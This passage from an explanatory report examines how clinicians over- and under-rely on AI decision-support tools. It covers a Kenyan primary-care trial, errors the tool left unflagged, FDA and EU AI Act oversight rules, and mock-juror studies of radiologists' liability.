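*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with less encouraging results for patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. When the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

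Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult, and more often rated their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for feverish patients. The trial had so few treatment failures that it could have missed a modest benefit. The extra time had also nearly disappeared, perhaps because clinicians had become used to the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

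An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28% of cases. Under-reliance seems to have been the bigger problem, even though the pop-ups were selective and usually right. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to act on the pop-ups.

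Individual patients can still benefit greatly. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led to a referral for a child who "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

### When the system is confidently wrong

Selective interruption can't help with errors that the system doesn't flag. In the 2025 study, physician raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where AI Consult's last response on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. Errors were less common after a green response, but the raters still found one in about a third of the treatment plans marked green. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests, which the raters found in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

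Penda's safety reports include three cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. In one, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

Even a well-calibrated model makes some errors that go unflagged. In the example of 1,000 cases, 40 of the 800 unflagged answers are wrong, as expected from a calibrated model that is 95% sure of each. Clinicians may also check unflagged answers less than before, as the lay participants in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment could have done when no message appeared. If clinicians accepted 52% of those errors instead of 40%, they would accept about five more, which would cancel the entire gain from selective friction.

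If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about 20 of the 100 errors get a flag. Friction then prevents three errors and adds about five, so the clinician makes about two more errors than without the flags.

A check that doesn't depend on the AI's own confidence could catch some of the errors the AI misses. GPT-4o could spot clinicians' mistakes at Penda partly because it had not made the decisions itself. If it had written the treatment plan, it might well have repeated any mistake when it checked the plan. A fixed rule, such as one that compares a prescription with the patient's recorded pregnancy or allergies, doesn't fail in the same ways as the model, but it covers only the dangers someone thought to include.

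Hospitals could also have experts review a random sample of unflagged cases. If 5% of unflagged suggestions are wrong, the experts would find about ten errors in 200 cases. Correcting those errors would directly protect few patients, but the reviews would show whether the system is much less reliable than its confidence suggests.

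## What do regulators and courts ask of these designs?

Hospitals and software companies choose these designs partly for legal and regulatory reasons. Regulators set conditions for the software, and if a patient is harmed, lawyers may examine the record of what the clinician saw and clicked. US guidance on medical software and the EU's AI Act both mention automation bias, but they mostly call for clinicians to be able to check the AI, and leave designers to decide whether to slow clinicians down.

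### US guidance on reviewing the AI's reasons

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
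- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives clinicians recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Under the first criterion, AI products that read mammograms, chest x-rays and CT scans are devices. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a written record could fall outside device regulation if it met the other three criteria.

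The FDA addresses automation bias under the fourth criterion. It reasons that the bias grows in urgent situations, because users don't have time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the criterion. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but the same software would be a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the previous guidance, from 2022, put this limit under the third criterion, and that the FDA has still not defined "time critical".

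In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made experts' harmful switches toward the AI's suggestions larger but not more frequent, which partly supports the FDA's reasoning.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for and which inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and validated it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or unexpected data. None of these recommendations includes a delay or a confirmation step. They give clinicians information for checking a suggestion, but in the experiments on explanations, clinicians who had some of this information still accepted many wrong suggestions.

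The third criterion may also be too permissive about ranked lists. The FDA accepts a prioritised list of options as support for the clinician's judgement, but in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when it headed such a list than when it was the only diagnosis shown.

### The EU's duty to enable awareness

*Article 14*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight, deals more directly with the interface. Providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight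 measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer, such as a hospital, to carry out.

Knowing that an AI makes errors is, by itself, weak protection against accepting them. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, most people who had seen a disclaimer knew that the AI made errors, but the group still accepted nearly a third of its wrong answers.

The same article sets a much more specific rule for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The article does not similarly require an independent reading of medical images.

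*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a radiologist who has two minutes per scan may be fully aware of automation bias but have no time to counter it, and the hospital controls that workload, not the AI system's provider.

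Article 14 won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules take effect for AI in regulated products under the amended *Article 113*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed those rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI-enabled devices and in vitro diagnostic tests (IVDs) remain in the high-risk category.

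The AI Act's requirements may change before they apply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism that lets the Commission limit them where a sector's own rules already give equivalent protection. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the medical device rules, and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The committee's proposals are a negotiating position and not yet law.

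### Must anyone prove that a warning works?

Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 requires medical software to have a warning or confirmation step, or requires evidence that such a step reduces over-reliance. The guidance says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to evaluate whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. It is non-binding, and developers can use other approaches that meet the statute.

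Manufacturers of regulated devices also face rules on risk management and usability, which may require them to test a warning they rely on to keep patients safe. Such a test could show that users notice and understand the warning without showing that they accept fewer wrong AI suggestions.

Regulators who wanted stronger proof would first have to define success. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to set clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias. Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would be natural measures, but regulators would have to decide how much of one to tolerate to reduce the other.

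It is also unsettled who would collect the data once a product is in use. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### How mock jurors judged a missed bleed

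Courts have given designers little guidance so far. Richard Anderson, head of The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Most of the evidence on how jurors might react therefore comes from hypothetical cases.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

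Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it, and had reached the same conclusion both times. AJMC (2026) reports that participants read an explanation of radiologists' duty of care to their patients, then decided whether this radiologist had met it.

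When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient and found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist did two. The difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33) is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and made it twice in the version with two readings. Participants therefore seem to have judged how carefully the radiologist worked as well as the result, although a slight majority still found a breach after two readings.

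The second version of the procedure combined reading the scan twice, which suggests diligence, with reading it first without AI, which suggests independence, so the experiment can't show which mattered. If only diligence mattered, a radiologist who looked again after seeing the AI's alert might get the same protection without a decide-first design. Participants also answered individually after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

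Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, mainly describes a different study by the same team, although the Axios article links to the *Nature Health* experiment at the end. The earlier study, published in *NEJM AI*, asked how jurors react when a radiologist and an AI disagree. It used two cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* lists its five conditions:

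| What participants read about the AI | Error rate they were given |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | None |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | None |
| The AI found the abnormality | None |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal |
| The AI found the abnormality | 50% of the scans it flags are normal |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed and participants saw no error rate, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality. The radiologist's mistake was the same either way, so participants were using the AI's answer as a standard for judging the radiologist.

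Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, dismissing one looks less careless. The validation results that the FDA wants developers to give clinicians could therefore help a clinician in court.

### What a record protects and what it exposes

Decide-first designs and confirmation steps record the clinician's judgement. Whether this record helps the clinician depends on who was right, the clinician or the AI.

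| What the record shows | Likely effect on the clinician's defence |
|---|---|
| The clinician and the AI both missed the problem | Helpful, since mock jurors were more lenient when the AI agreed |
| The AI was right, and the clinician rejected its answer after one reading | Harmful, since about three quarters of mock jurors found a breach |
| The AI was right, and the clinician rejected its answer after reading with and without it | Less harmful, since about half found a breach |
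| The clinician was right at first, then switched to the AI's wrong answer | Not tested in either experiment, but possibly very harmful |

The last row matters most for over-reliance, because both experiments involved radiologists who missed an abnormality by themselves. A decide-first product could record each time a clinician switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and a patient's lawyer could use the first answer to argue that the clinician had known better.

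A clinician who worries about such records may find it safest to accept every AI flag. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, half of them wrongly, and a radiologist dismisses 40 of the flags, 37 of them correctly. This spares 37 patients an unnecessary follow-up but leaves three with a missed abnormality and a record that the radiologist rejected the alert. Those three have obvious grounds for a lawsuit, while the benefit to the other 37 is unlikely to come up in court. Accepting all 100 flags would avoid this legal risk but lead to 50 unnecessary follow-ups.

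Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the mock-juror research, told Axios that this kind of defensive medicine is one of his concerns. In his earlier chest x-ray experiment, radiologists followed slightly more of the AI's false alarms when they believed its result would stay on file, a possible sign of it.

Anderson argues that a physician can also be in legal jeopardy for following an AI recommendation that departs from the current standard of care. An interface that demands a typed reason only for overrides makes disagreement slower and more visible. However, a specific reason, such as a motion artefact that resembles blood, might later persuade a jury that the clinician had thought about the alert.

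Bernstein told AJMC that reading a scan twice takes radiology practices longer but will reduce legal liability when the radiologist misses something. Hospitals could therefore adopt decide-first designs to reduce liability, even though the evidence that these designs make clinicians more accurate is mixed. A radiologist who enters a careless first answer would leave much the same record as one who studied the scan.

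### Do confirmation steps shift the blame?

Critics argue that the current arrangement makes clinicians responsible for systems they don't control. Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted in Bettelheim's article, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people see the human operator as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They found that physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

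Medical Protection, a UK organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, fears that clinicians will become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice. This could happen in England and Wales partly because, as *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains, courts there have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A patient therefore can't use the Act's strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, against the maker of stand-alone AI.

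A confirmation step could add to the problem, because a clinician who ticks a box that reads "I have reviewed this suggestion" gives the company evidence that a human made the decision, even if the clinician ticks it 60 times a day out of habit. Contracts can have a similar effect. Bettelheim reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

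Under a policy adopted in November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) will seek new laws to protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants vendors to be liable for defective products, and hospitals to share responsibility when they require staff to use a particular AI. One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot verify. In that case, a confirmation step would only record the physician's consent.

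The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that someone has to answer for the decision, and the clinician is often the only person who has examined the patient and can still stop a mistake. Clinicians would also have less reason to check AI suggestions if they bore no responsibility for the ones they accepted. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes a framework in which the AMA insists that doctors remain central to patient care. It is hard for doctors to claim that role while disclaiming responsibility for the results.

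Accountability doesn't have to fall on one party. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, defends negligence law because courts can fit it to the facts of each case. Courts can ask who owed the patient a duty, what standard applied and whether a breach caused the harm. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, similarly told Axios that different parties are responsible in different cases.

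On that approach, a court could give a confirmation click more weight when the clinician had the relevant evidence on the screen, enough time to read it and a real choice to disagree. If the software hid its inputs, or the hospital allowed ten seconds per case, the click would be weak evidence that the clinician took care, and more of the blame would belong to whoever set those conditions. Reminding clinicians of their responsibility is no substitute for giving them evidence, time and a real choice. A similar reminder did not significantly increase checking in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues.
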